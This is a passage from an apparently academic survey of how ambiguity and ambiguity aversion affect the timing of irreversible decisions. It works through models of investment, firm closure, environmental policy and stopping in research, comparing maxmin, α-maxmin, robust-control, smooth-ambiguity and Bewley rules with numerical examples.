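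The firm waits longer when risk is higher, but waits less when it is unsure how high the risk is. This result holds only if the value of the finished project does not fall when volatility rises. If limited capacity kept the factory from benefiting fully from high demand, large swings in demand would reduce its average profit, and high volatility would be the worst case for a firm that had already built. Ambiguity about volatility would then lower the value of investing now as well as the value of waiting, and could delay investment.

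### What is ambiguous and when to act

The table shows how more ambiguity affects a decision maker who follows the maxmin rule. The entries about lags and project lives compare κ = 0.1 with no ambiguity for the firm with a 6% discount rate, a 2% growth rate and 20% volatility.

| What is ambiguous | Effect on timing |
|---|---|
| Future values or offers, when acting pays a known sum | Sooner |
| The payoff from acting, with beliefs about waiting unchanged | Later |
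| Profits from a permanent project, before and after investing | Later |
| Profits from a project with a limited life | Sooner below about 44 years, later above |
| The value of a project delivered after a lag | Sooner below about 15 years, later above |
| The growth of a cost that the firm can fix when it invests | Sooner |
| A final cost that the firm learns only after it has committed | Later |
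| Future volatility, when it does not affect the value of the finished project | Sooner |

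## Whether waiting is itself exposed to ambiguity

An investor who waits gives up some profit but can still turn the project down. Other decision makers keep incurring losses while they wait. A firm that delays closing has to cover its losses, and a government that delays a pollution policy lets pollution build up. When the size of these losses is unknown, ambiguity aversion can make waiting less attractive than acting.

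### A firm that may close down

Apart from investment, Miao and Wang apply their model to a firm that can stay open or close for good. In each period that it stays open, it earns a profit x and pays a fixed cost c. If it closes, it receives a single payment γ, for example from selling its machines. As in their investment examples, x comes from the same reference distribution in every period, and the firm trusts that distribution with weight 1 − ε. It closes when x falls below a threshold x*, which solves

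(1 − β)γ = x* − c + β(1 − ε) E[max(x − x*, 0)].

The left side is the interest the firm could earn on the closing payment. The right side is what the firm earns by staying open one more period, plus the value of the chance that the next profit will be better. Because of that chance, the firm stays open through some losses. Ambiguity makes the chance look smaller, so the firm closes sooner.

Suppose x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the fixed cost is 1, β is 0.9, and closing pays nothing. The last column shows the averages if the reference distribution is correct.

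| ε | Closing threshold x* | Largest loss the firm accepts | Average number of draws until it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0 |

An ε of 0.1 barely changed the threshold of the investor who receives a known sum, but it has a large effect on the firm's threshold. A higher threshold makes the firm more likely to close next period anyway, so it has even less reason to bear a loss now. With ε = 1, the firm closes as soon as profit fails to cover the fixed cost.

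More risk has the opposite effect. A firm that knows x lies between 0.5 and 1.5 closes at 0.74, but widening the range to between 0 and 2 lowers the threshold to 0.48. The standard theory therefore predicts that firms hold on longest when business is riskiest. Miao and Wang (2004) thought this fitted badly with the many quick exits from the IT industry in the preceding years. They suggested that firms in a recession are less sure when demand will recover, but they did not test this, and a fall in demand alone would also close firms.

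The firm may also be unsure what it will get for closing. Miao and Wang let it trust a reference distribution for γ with weight 1 − η and put the remaining weight on the lowest possible payment, γ₀. The condition becomes

(1 − β)[(1 − η)E[γ] + ηγ₀] = x* − c + β(1 − ε) E[max(x − x*, 0)].

A higher η lowers the left side, so the firm closes later. Suppose that closing yields zero on average but could yield anything from −1 to 1, because cleaning up the site may cost more than the machines sell for. If η is 0.5 and the firm has no doubts about its profits, the threshold falls from 0.48 to 0.30.

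If ε and η are both 0.5, the threshold is 0.78, so the firm closes sooner than it would without ambiguity. To bring the threshold back to 0.48, the firm would have to plan for a closing cost of 2.6. The cost has to be this high because the firm pays it only once, and with β at 0.9 just a tenth of it counts against each period's profit. Ambiguity about acting outweighed ambiguity about waiting when an investor bought a stream of profits, but here the firm keeps the stream by waiting, so ambiguity about waiting has the larger effect.

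### Two irreversibilities in environmental policy

A government deciding whether to limit pollution also faces losses while it waits. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, warns that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can mislead when outcomes are uncertain and the government could adopt the policy later. Part of a policy's cost is sunk. A power station that installs scrubbers to remove sulphur from its smoke cannot get the money back if sulphur turns out to be harmless. The sunk cost is a reason to wait, as it was for the factory.

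Pollution can be irreversible too. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of years, so a government that delays may be unable to undo the extra damage. Pindyck calls the permanent damage that an early policy avoids a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to act. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) includes both the sunk cost of a policy and irreversible damage in one model.

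In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, pointed out that society has a reason to hold back from projects that do irreversible damage. Suppose that a dam would earn 5 this year and 20 afterwards, and would permanently flood a valley. If the valley survives, it will prove to be worth either 40 or nothing, with equal chances. Building now is worth 25. If the planner will learn nothing about the valley, leaving it alone this year is worth only 20, whether the dam is built next year or never, so the planner should build now.

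Now suppose that the planner will know the valley's worth by next year. They can then keep the valley if it is worth 40 and build the dam if it is worth nothing, so leaving it alone this year is worth

½ × 40 + ½ × 20 = 30.

The increase from 20 to 30 is the quasi-option value of preservation, which is the value of being able to use later information. The planner has this value only while the valley exists. The argument does not involve ambiguity, because the planner knows the odds.

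For a polluting economy, emitting is irreversible, like flooding the valley, so quasi-option value favours an early policy. But money spent on abatement equipment can't be recovered either, so keeping that money also has an option value, which favours waiting. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) includes both effects and finds that the permanence of climate change adds value to early action only if there is some chance that society will later want to take back past emissions and be unable to.

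### When damage may grow at an unknown rate

Asano (2008), in *Precautionary Principle and the Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Ambiguity*, adds ambiguity to Pindyck's problem. Emissions add E to the stock of a pollutant each year, and the stock decays at rate δ. Each unit of the stock imposes a social cost X per year, which changes at random according to

dX = αX dt + σX dB.

X may rise because the population grows, or fall because somebody invents a way to limit the harm. At any time the government can pay I to end emissions permanently. It knows the policy's cost and how the stock evolves, but it faces κ-ignorance about the growth rate of X.

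Nishimura and Ozaki's firm feared slow growth, because it was going to earn the profits. Asano's government fears fast growth, because society bears the cost, so its worst case is a growth rate of α + κσ. It will suffer from the pollution already in the air whatever it does, and that part drops out of the comparison. The policy removes only the damage from later emissions. Asano's threshold for X can be rearranged as

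X* = (r + ½σ²b)(r + δ − α − κσ) × I/E,

where r is the discount rate and b is the positive root of

½σ²b(b − 1) + (α + κσ)b = r.

More ambiguity lowers both bracketed terms, so the government acts sooner. Asano proves this for a pollutant that never decays, such as mercury, and gives a condition under which it also holds for pollutants that do decay. The rearranged formula shows that this condition is always met.

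The first bracket also appears in Nishimura and Ozaki's threshold for current profit, which ambiguity raises. The mathematics is the same in both models, but the worst case is at the opposite end of the range because building a factory exposes the firm to ambiguity about future growth, while ending emissions protects the government from it.

The table uses the same discount rate (6%), reference growth rate (2%) and volatility (20%) as for the firm with a patent. The pollutant never decays, E is 1 and the policy costs 1,000.

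| | Known growth rate | Ambiguity (κ = 0.1) | More risk (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage avoided, per unit of X | 625 | 2,500 | 625 |
| Damage avoided per unit of cost at which the government acts | 2.37 | 4.30 | 3.15 |
| Threshold X* | 3.79 | 1.72 | 5.04 |

Ambiguity makes the government demand a larger margin over the cost of the policy, but it also quadruples the damage the government expects to avoid, so the threshold falls by more than half. More risk, by contrast, raises the threshold, as Pindyck found. If the pollutant decayed at 50% a year, the same ambiguity would lower the threshold by only 12%, because a mistake about future damage matters less when the pollution soon disappears.

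Asano's wording can confuse readers in the same way as Nishimura and Ozaki's. He reports that ambiguity decreases "the value of adopting" the policy. By this he means the total cost society still bears after adoption, including damage from the existing stock, written as a negative number. But ambiguity increases the advantage of adopting the policy over never adopting it.

### How much of the hurry comes from ambiguity aversion

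A Bayesian government would also worry about fast growth. Suppose it gives equal weight to permanent growth rates of 0% and 4%. Ending emissions then avoids damage of 278 per unit of X at the low rate and 2,500 at the high rate, an average of 1,389. This is more than twice the 625 that the government would calculate from the average growth rate of 2%. Because damage compounds, raising the growth rate from 2% to 4% adds far more damage than lowering it from 2% to 0% removes.

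A government that had to decide now or never would adopt the policy at an X of 1.60 if it knew that growth was 2%, at 0.72 if it were Bayesian, and at 0.40 under the maxmin rule. The spread of possible growth rates accounts for nearly three-quarters of this fall, and ambiguity aversion accounts for the rest. Averaging made no difference in the factory example because the factory's value rose linearly with the probability of a boom.

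A Bayesian government that can wait will also learn which growth rate is right. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, study this case with a model much like Asano's. The social cost of pollution has a trend of either +α or −α. The government starts with a single prior, watches the cost and updates the probability that the trend is upward. It should adopt the policy once that probability exceeds a threshold that rises over time, so it needs stronger evidence after years of waiting than it did at the start.

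Basei and colleagues calculate that, for their chosen parameter values, higher volatility delays the policy on average, as in the standard theory. Moving the two trends further apart brings the policy forward, although it makes the government more uncertain about the trend. They explain that very different trends are easier to tell apart, so the government learns sooner whether to act.

The calculation has two limitations. The average covers only cases where the government eventually adopts the policy, and Basei and colleagues also find that moving the trends further apart makes the government more likely either to act at once or never to act. Moving them apart also raises the expected damage, again because of compounding. With equal weights on the two trends, the average social cost after fifty years is 1.5 times today's if α is 2% and 3.8 times today's if α is 4%. The government may therefore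 act sooner partly because expected damage is higher, not only because it learns faster.

### Does ambiguity aversion justify the precautionary principle?

Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development is the best-known statement of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing serious or irreversible damage should not delay cost-effective measures merely because the science is unsettled. Asano notes that European countries and Canada had adopted the principle, while the United States held that policies should wait for better science. He offers his result as an economic foundation for the principle.

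Asano's result goes further than Principle 15, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. In his model, more ambiguity is a reason to act sooner, and can even be a reason to act at almost any price. In the example, as κ approaches 0.2, the worst-case growth rate approaches the discount rate and the threshold for a pollutant that never decays falls towards zero. At κ = 0.19 the threshold is 0.16, less than a twentieth of its level without ambiguity. A government with these beliefs would approve measures that few people would call cost-effective.

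The result also depends on the government knowing what the policy will cost. A government that learns the cost only after committing plans for the highest possible cost, as a firm would in the same position. If the cost could reach 2,200 instead of 1,000, the threshold in the example rises from 1.72 back to 3.79, and the two kinds of ambiguity cancel out. If it could be higher still, the ambiguity-averse government waits longer than one that knows both the cost and the growth rate. Doubt about whether the policy works also raises the threshold. A government that fears the policy will remove only half of the emissions waits until the social cost is twice as high before it acts.

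The maxmin rule favors early environmental policy when the damage is ambiguous and the policy is well understood, and delay when the damage is well understood but the policy might be ruinously expensive or useless. Both sides of a dispute over climate policy could therefore appeal to it, one citing the worst case for the climate and the other the worst case for the economy.

Precaution can also mean holding back, as in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, which defines the precautionary principle as a cap on the use of a risky technology. The decision maker cannot adjust the cap for a fixed period. Using the technology may cause an irreversible catastrophe, which becomes more likely once past use crosses a tipping point. If the probability of catastrophe were ambiguous and the benefits of the technology were known, the maxmin rule would favour less use. It could favour more use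 if the technology were a vaccine and nobody knew how fast the disease would spread without it.

Ambiguity can justify more caution in one place and less in another when the decision is how much to do rather than when to do it. In *Model Uncertainty, Ambiguity and the Precautionary Principle*, Vardas and Xepapadeas (2008) consider a manager who harvests two competing species and does not fully trust the model of how they grow. They treat planning for the worst case as a formal version of the precautionary principle, because the worst case may be extinction. They then ask how much harvesting must change to keep the expected populations at the levels they would have if the manager trusted the model.

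In one numerical example, the manager starts by harvesting both species at a rate of 0.5. If random shocks tend to hit the two species together, with a correlation of about 0.7, the manager must lower the rates by 0.126 and 0.134 in the first period. If the correlation is −0.99, so that whatever harms one species tends to help the other, the manager lowers the rate for one species by 0.025 but raises it for the other by 0.008.

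The example counts less against the principle than it seems to, because Vardas and Xepapadeas assume that the worst case is a downward push on two underlying sources of randomness. With a correlation of −0.99, this pushes the second species up, so it is not the worst case for that species. A manager who mainly feared losing the second species would plan for a different worst case and might harvest less of that species.

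A government may also have more than one way to protect itself. Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas (2011), in *Pollution Control with Uncertain Stock Dynamics*, examine the maxim that greater uncertainty calls for more aggressive prevention, using a model where the government is unsure how pollution accumulates. In the version described in a seminar notice, FEEM's *When, and how, to be precautious* (2011), the government first invests in adaptation and then decides how much to emit. More ambiguity need not lead to both more adaptation and deeper emission cuts, because a country that has built high sea walls suffers less from each further tonne of carbon dioxide and so has less reason to cut emissions.

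Some defences of the principle don't use the maxmin rule. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) interpreted it using ordinary cost-benefit analysis with known probabilities. Quiggin (2004) bases it instead on the idea that formal models of choice are incomplete. A set of priors can represent doubt about the probabilities only of outcomes that somebody has thought to include. If nobody has yet imagined the most serious harm from a pollutant, that harm is missing from every distribution in the set, and the government plans for a worst case that is milder than what could happen.

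## How much weight the worst case gets

Under the maxmin rule, only the worst distribution counts, and few people are that cautious. Several other rules for choosing under ambiguity give the worst case only part of the weight. Under those rules, some of the results on timing still hold and others reverse.

### A little weight on the best case

The α-maxmin rule averages the best and worst expected values of an option. Writers disagree about whether α is the weight on the best case or on the worst. If λ is the weight on the best case, an option f is worth

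λ × max E[f] + (1 − λ) × min E[f],

where the maximum and minimum are over the set of priors. When λ is 0 this is the maxmin rule, and when λ is 1 the decision maker looks only at the best case.

Schröder, in *Investment under Ambiguity with the Best and Worst in Mind*, applies the rule to Nishimura and Ozaki's permanent project. Under κ-ignorance, profit grows at μ + κσ in the best case and μ − κσ in the worst, so the finished project is worth

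π × [ λ/(ρ − μ − κσ) + (1 − λ)/(ρ − μ + κσ) ].

For the firm with a discount rate of 6%, a reference growth rate of 2%, a volatility of 20% and κ = 0.1, each unit of current profit is worth 25 at the reference growth rate, 16.7 in the worst case and 50 in the best. The best case is 25 above the reference value and the worst case only 8.3 below it, so a weight of one quarter on the best case and three quarters on the worst gives a value of 25. With these weights, if the firm had to invest now or never, it would behave as if it knew the growth rate was 2%. With more weight on the best case, it would invest at a lower profit than a firm that did know.

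The more ambiguity there is, the less weight the firm has to put on the best case to value the project as highly as it would without ambiguity. At κ = 0.19, a weight of 2.5% is enough. Schröder proves that for any positive weight on the best case, once ambiguity is high enough, more of it raises the project's value. With a weight of 10%, for example, the value of a unit of profit falls from 25 to 20 as κ rises from 0 to 0.1, then rises, passing 25 again at κ = 0.16.

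This happens because a project can never be worth less than zero, but its value has no upper limit. As the best-case growth rate approaches the discount rate, the value of a permanent stream of profits goes to infinity, so the best case dominates the average even when its weight is tiny. The finding therefore depends heavily on the project lasting forever. If the project lasts twenty years, the firm must put a weight of 44% on the best case at κ = 0.1, and 38% at κ = 0.19, to value it as highly as a firm that knows the growth rate. In the two-period factory, where value rises linearly with the chance of a boom, the required weight is exactly one half.

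When the firm can choose its date, Schröder solves only for pure pessimism and pure optimism, because intermediate weights lead the firm to change its plans. The pure pessimist is Nishimura and Ozaki's firm, which invests when profit reaches 0.106 instead of 0.095. The pure optimist invests at 0.086. Optimism therefore hastens investment in a permanent project and, Schröder adds, makes a job seeker hold out longer for a good offer before accepting a known wage. Both effects are the reverse of the standard results under ambiguity aversion.

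Giving up a project can have an ambiguous payoff too. In Schröder's most extreme example, investing costs 10 and walking away brings an average payoff anywhere from −10 to 10. A pure pessimist expects walking away to cost 10, so invests even if the project is worth almost nothing. A pure optimist expects to gain 10 by walking away, and invests only if the project is worth at least 20.

### Applying the weights one step at a time

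Roubaud, Lapied and Kast (2010), in *Real Options under Ambiguity*, allow for both aversion to ambiguity and a taste for it, using a rule that never leads the firm to abandon its plan. In their model, profit moves up or down by the same amount in each short period. Someone who knew the odds would give each move a weight of one half. Their decision maker gives the better move a weight of c and the worse move 1 − c, where c is below one half for someone who dislikes ambiguity and above one half for someone who likes it.

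If the moves are +1 and −1, their weighted average is m = 2c − 1 and their variance is s² = 4c(1 − c). As the periods become shorter, profit comes to follow

dπ = (μ + mσ)π dt + sσπ dB.

Roubaud and colleagues call this a Choquet-Brownian motion, after Gustave Choquet, whose method of integration handles weights that do not behave like probabilities. Ambiguity aversion lowers the growth rate, as under κ-ignorance, but also lowers the volatility.

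For the same firm, c = 0.45 gives a growth rate of zero and a volatility of 19.9%. The firm invests once profit reaches 0.106, as it did with κ = 0.1. With c = 0.55 it invests at 0.086, like the pure optimist. Lower volatility makes waiting less attractive, which slightly shortens the delay, but the effect matters only when aversion is strong. With c = 0.25 the firm expects profit to shrink by 8% a year and invests at 0.164. Under κ-ignorance, a firm with the same worst-case growth rate would wait until profit reached 0.171.

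Roubaud and colleagues conclude from simulations, rather than a proof, that ambiguity aversion delays investment in a permanent project and that a taste for ambiguity hastens it. The simulations suggest that even mild aversion causes some delay, which seems to contradict Schröder's finding that a little optimism can cancel the delay.

The two results differ because Schröder averages the values of whole projects, while Roubaud and colleagues reapply their weights in each period. Suppose a firm puts a weight of one quarter on growth of 4% and three quarters on growth of 0%. If it averages the growth rates at each moment, it expects growth of 1% and values a unit of profit at 20. If it averages the lifetime values, it gets 25, because the fast-growing project's lifetime value includes decades of compounding.

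### Plans that the investor will not carry out

Averaging over whole plans has another drawback. Suppose that a price will move twice, and that the chance of a rise at each move may be anywhere from ¼ to ¾. An investor gives equal weight to the best and worst cases. The investment pays 100 if the price rises twice. After one rise, the investor can instead stop and take 55. Otherwise, the investment pays nothing.

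At the start, holding out for two rises is worth

½ × 56.25 + ½ × 6.25 = 31.25,

and planning to stop after one rise is worth

½ × 41.25 + ½ × 13.75 = 27.5.

The investor plans to hold out, but if the price rises, holding out is worth ½ × 75 + ½ × 25 = 50, so the investor takes the 55.

The set of priors here is rectangular, which would have prevented such a reversal under the maxmin rule. Under α-maxmin, the reversal occurs because the weights are fixed. A first rise is three times as likely in the best case as in the worst, so a Bayesian who began with equal weights on these two cases would now favour the best case by three to one and value holding out at 62.5. The α-maxmin investor instead goes back to equal weights. Schröder traces the problem to sequences in which a good period follows a bad one, or the reverse. These sequences get a weight of 2λ(1 − λ) when the investor values the plan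 one step at a time but no weight when they value it from the start, so the problem disappears only if λ is 0 or 1.

In *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, Huang and Yu (2021) treat such a decision as a game between the investor's present and future selves. The present self cannot bind later selves, so it chooses the best response to what they will do. An equilibrium is a stopping rule that no self wants to overturn. To find one, they start with any rule and add to its stopping states every state in which the present self would rather stop than leave the decision to later selves. They repeat this step, and the rules converge to an equilibrium.

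In their real-options problem, the investor may at any time exchange an asset worth X for a fixed sum K, for a payoff of K − X. The investor knows only the ranges in which the asset's growth rate and volatility lie. If no growth rate in the range is negative, the best equilibrium is to act when X falls to

a* = K × M/(1 + M), where M = λm₂ + (1 − λ)m₁.

The numbers m₁ and m₂ measure how heavily the investor discounts a payment that arrives when X has fallen far enough. The larger one, m₁, is calculated from the highest growth rate and lowest volatility, which is the worst case because X then takes longest to fall.

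Suppose K is 100, the growth rate and discount rate are both 4%, and volatility is between 20% and 40%. Then m₁ is 2 and m₂ is 0.5. A pure pessimist acts when X falls to 66.7, someone who gives the two cases equal weight acts at 55.6, and a pure optimist waits until 33.3. The more pessimistic investor acts sooner, as in Miao and Wang's model, where the payoff from acting is also known. Putting a weight of 0.1 on the best case lowers the threshold only slightly, from 66.7 to 64.9.

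Huang and Yu's loose definition of an equilibrium also admits any threshold between a* and K, even when the investor knows the odds, because a self gains nothing by waiting if its successors will stop a moment later. Huang and Yu choose a* because they can prove that no other equilibrium gives a higher value at any level of X. They can't always choose this way if the growth rate may be negative. In their numerical examples of this case, the investor acts at both low and high levels of X in some equilibria, and which equilibrium is better depends on the current level of X.

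### Penalties for distant distributions

Robust control, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics, starts from a reference distribution P₀ that the decision maker trusts more than any other. As in Flor and Hesel's model of ambiguous costs, an imaginary opponent chooses a worse distribution Q but pays a penalty for moving away from P₀. An option f is worth

min { E_Q[f] + R(Q, P₀)/A },

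where the minimum is over all distributions Q, and A measures how much the decision maker distrusts P₀. R is the relative entropy, a measure of distance that is zero when Q equals P₀ and grows as they diverge.

In the two-period factory example, let the reference chance of a boom be one half and A be 0.02. Building now is worth 3.9 and waiting is worth 24.2, so the gain from waiting rises from 7.3 to 20.3. With the customer's contract, which guarantees 120 next year if the firm builds now, building now is worth 29.1, so the firm builds at once.

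Each option has its own worst case. The firm evaluates building now as if the chance of a boom were 10%, and waiting as if it were 19%. A slump does more harm to a firm that has built than to one that has waited, so the opponent will accept a larger penalty to make a slump likely if the firm builds. Huang and Yu note that stopping problems with an entropy penalty remain dynamically consistent. However, the penalty requires a reference distribution, which a decision maker facing a wholly new technology may lack.

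### Smooth ambiguity

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. The decision maker gives each distribution in the set a weight wᵢ, as a Bayesian would, but dislikes options whose expected value varies from one distribution to another. An option is worth

φ⁻¹( Σ wᵢ φ(Eᵢ[f]) ),

where Eᵢ[f] is its expected value under distribution i and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the decision maker is a Bayesian. If φ bends downward, bad expected values count for more than good ones, and with an extreme bend the rule approaches maxmin.

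Suppose that the chance of a boom is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal weights, and that φ(x) = −e^(−0.1x). Building now has an expected value of 7.3 or 50.9, and under the rule it is worth 14.1. Waiting has an expected value of 21.8 or 50.9, and under the rule it is worth 28.2. The gain from waiting rather than building now is again 14.1, about twice the Bayesian's gain of 7.3. With the customer's contract, building is worth 29.1, so the firm builds at once.

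Under this rule, the effect of ambiguity aversion disappears in continuous time. Suppose an asset grows by either 0% or 4% a year. The two expected values differ by 4% over a year, but only by about 0.01% over a day. The loss from a curved φ depends on the square of this difference, so each day's loss is about 1/365² of a year's loss. Over 365 days, the losses add up to only about 1/365 of the original effect, and this total shrinks to zero as the periods get shorter. *Real Options under Choquet-Brownian Ambiguity* (Roubaud, Lapied and Kast, 2010) credits Costis Skiadas with this result.

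Archankul and Thijssen (2025), in *Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity*, avoid the problem by increasing the curvature of φ as the periods get shorter, a method they take from Hansen and Sargent. In the limit, the smooth model becomes a robust-control problem with an entropy penalty. They apply it to the problem of a manager who pays to hold an inventory, such as a cash reserve, and can increase or reduce it at a cost. The manager does not know the inventory's trend and learns about it by watching the inventory change.

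In their numerical results, ambiguity makes the manager act earlier and leave the inventory alone over a narrower range of levels. Archankul and other co-authors had found the same effect with the maxmin rule, so it does not come from extreme pessimism. The result resembles Miao and Wang's for a firm that may close, because a manager who does nothing is exposed to ambiguous costs. But the manager can adjust the inventory again later, so only the money spent on each adjustment is irreversible.

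### Acting only when every distribution agrees

Truman Bewley proposed a rule in 1986 that compares options under each distribution separately. The decision maker leaves the status quo only for an option with a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Two options can't be ranked if each is better under some distribution, so preferences are incomplete. Bewley assumes that people keep the status quo in such cases, which he calls inertia.

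Bewley's rule and the maxmin rule give different answers for the factory with the customer's contract. Building now is worth 29.1, and waiting is worth anything from 21.8 to 50.9 if the chance of a boom is between 0.3 and 0.7. The maxmin firm compares 29.1 with 21.8 and builds. A firm that follows Bewley's rule and regards waiting as the status quo does not build, because waiting would be better if the chance were 0.7. It would build at once only if it were sure that the chance was below 0.4.

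Bewley's firm leaves the status quo only if the change is better under every distribution it considers, so more ambiguity can never make it more willing to change. The rule favours delay only when delay is the status quo. Suppose the government in Asano's model must decide now or never. Ending emissions costs 1,000 and avoids damage of between 278 and 2,500 for each unit of the social cost X. If emitting is the status quo, Bewley's rule ends emissions only when X is above 3.60. If a ban is the status quo and lifting it would save the 1,000, the rule lifts the ban only when X is below 0.40. Under the maxmin rule, the government prefers no emissions whenever X is above 0.40, whatever the current policy.

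### Which results need extreme pessimism

The table shows how much the firm gains by waiting instead of investing in the factory now, so a positive figure means the firm waits. The chance of a boom is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the maxmin and α-maxmin rules, and a boom has a weight of c in the Choquet row.

| Rule | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, chance of one half | 7.3 | 7.3 |
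| Maxmin | 14.5 | −7.3 |
| α-maxmin, weight of 0.1 on the best case | 13.1 | −4.4 |
| Choquet weights, c = 0.35 | 12.7 | −3.6 |
| Robust control, A = 0.02 | 20.3 | −4.9 |
| Smooth ambiguity, chance of 0.3 or 0.7 | 14.1 | −0.9 |
| α-maxmin, weight of 0.75 on the best case | 3.6 | 14.5 |

Every ambiguity-averse rule raises the first figure and lowers the second. Ambiguity can therefore delay a project with uncertain profits, or hasten one with a known payoff, even when the firm is not extremely pessimistic. Whether the firm changes its decision depends on how strong its aversion is. With the contract, the α-maxmin firm builds at once only if it gives the best case a weight below one quarter. A liking for ambiguity has the opposite effect on both figures.

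Miao and Wang's result that total ignorance leads to the NPV rule depends on extreme pessimism. In the earlier example, a project costs 1 and may be worth up to 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the investor gives the best case a weight of 0.1, the chance to see one more project is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The investor would then turn down a project worth 1.05, even though its NPV is positive, at 0.05.

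Because growth compounds, fast growth has a large effect on the decision even at a small weight, at least when the decision maker averages lifetime values. Fast growth is the best case for an investor, so a small weight on it can cancel the delay that ambiguity causes in a permanent investment. For a now-or-never decision, a weight of one quarter cancels the effect of ambiguity. A government deciding when to stop pollution faces the opposite situation, since fast growth is its worst case and ambiguity can hasten the policy even if that case gets little weight. With growth between 0% and 4%, a weight of only 16% on fast growth is enough for the government to value the policy more highly than it would if it knew growth was 2%.

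## Whether waiting brings information

The firm in Nishimura and Ozaki's model learns nothing about the growth rate by waiting, because under κ-ignorance the range of possible rates never narrows. Even after twenty years of falling profit, the firm would still consider any growth rate from 0% to 4% a year possible. It waits only for profit to rise. The investor in Miao and Wang's model also learns nothing about the odds by waiting, because the investor's set of priors is the same in every period.

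This is a reasonable approximation for a growth rate. Even if the rate never changed, an estimate of it from T years of profits would have a standard error of σ/√T. With a volatility σ of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points after 25 years and 2 points after a century, so the firm could hardly tell a growth rate of 0% from one of 4%.

Other unknowns resolve faster. A clinical trial may show within a few years whether a drug works. A firm that can run one has a reason to wait even if market conditions never improve, as in the trial-run example. The trial in that example happened only once, but in most research somebody also has to decide when to stop. Ambiguity affects this decision in ways it cannot for a firm with a fixed set of priors.

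### A worst case that changes along the way

In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) study a decision maker who searches for proof before making an irreversible choice. One of their examples is a biotech company testing a new drug. If the drug works, a conclusive breakthrough arrives at rate λ, so the chance of one in a short time dt is λdt. If the drug doesn't work, no breakthrough ever comes. Searching costs c per unit of time. The company can stop at any time and either develop or abandon the drug.

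Take a Bayesian company first. As time passes without a breakthrough, the probability p that the drug works falls. Another moment of search costs c dt. With chance λp dt it produces a breakthrough, which saves the company from abandoning a good drug. The company should therefore give up when p falls to

c / [λ(u_Rr − u_Rℓ)],

where u_Rr is the payoff from developing a drug that works and u_Rℓ is the payoff from abandoning one.

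Suppose λ is 1, c is 0.1, the right choice pays 1 and the wrong one pays 0. The stopping probability is then 0.1. Each unit of time without a breakthrough divides the odds that the drug works by e, about 2.72. A company that starts at a probability of 0.6 gives up after 2.60 units of time, and one that starts at 0.75 gives up after 3.30.

Now suppose that the company regards every starting probability from 0.6 to 0.75 as possible and follows the maxmin rule. As evidence comes in, it applies Bayes' rule to each probability separately (prior-by-prior updating). After 2.60 units of time without a breakthrough, the range runs from 0.10 to 0.18. The company is now more pessimistic about the drug, but the odds at the top of the range are still twice the odds at the bottom, so the relative disagreement between its priors has not shrunk.

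At the start, the best plan is to search until time 2.60. Its average payoff is 0.83 if the drug works and 0.74 if it does not, because a useless drug means paying for the whole search. The worst case is therefore the lowest probability that the drug works, 0.6, and 2.60 is the best stopping time for that probability.

At 2.60, the company has already spent the money on the search and is about to abandon the drug. It now fears abandoning a drug that works, so its worst case is the highest probability that the drug works, 0.18. Under that probability, abandoning the drug at once is worth 0.82 and searching until 3.30 is worth 0.84, so the company keeps searching. Evaluated from the start, however, searching until 3.30 is worth 0.788 in the worst case, less than the 0.796 from stopping at 2.60.

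The company knew from the beginning that it might reach 2.60 without a breakthrough, and it knew what it would believe if it did, so nothing unexpected has happened.

### Buying consistency with a larger set of priors

Rectangular sets of priors remove this conflict. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prove that, given their other axioms, a maxmin decision maker is dynamically consistent if and only if the set of priors is rectangular and the decision maker updates it prior by prior. Any set can be expanded to the smallest rectangular set that contains it by adding distributions that combine the next-step probabilities of one prior with the later conditional probabilities of another.

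For the biotech company, the added distributions include some in which breakthroughs arrive as rarely as the 0.6 prior implies, while an abandoned drug turns out to be good as often as the 0.75 prior implies. The company therefore worries about both possibilities from the start. Under this larger set, the best plan is to search until 3.24, which is worth 0.768, compared with 0.760 for stopping at 2.60. The company still wants to follow this plan when the time comes.

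The added distributions do not correspond to any single opinion about the drug, and they lower the company's valuation of its opportunity from 0.796 to 0.768. How the set must be enlarged also depends on when information arrives, because Epstein and Schneider define rectangularity relative to a timetable of news. If the company received its results in one batch instead of continuously, the same opinions about the drug would require a different set of distributions.

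Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency "may be limiting", but they argue that a theory without it cannot predict behaviour without a further assumption about how a person's present and future selves settle their differences. The problem is not specific to the maxmin rule. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the smooth ambiguity model needs a similar condition.

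### Refusing to learn

Epstein and Ji apply the rectangular approach to a version of Ellsberg's experiment in which the person can learn before betting. A winning bet pays 1. The known urn is half red. In the unknown urn, the share of red balls is either ½ + α or ½ − α. Before choosing a bet, the person can watch a signal Z that moves according to

dZ = θ dt + σ dB,

where θ is α if the urn favours red and −α if it favours blue. Watching costs c per unit of time. The person thinks that the probability of a bias towards red is somewhere between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2.

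Epstein and Ji prove that the person should refuse to watch at all, and bet on the known urn at once, if (1 + ε)/2 is at least r̂, where r̂ solves

2 ln(r/(1 − r)) − 1/r + 1/(1 − r) = 2α³/(cσ²).

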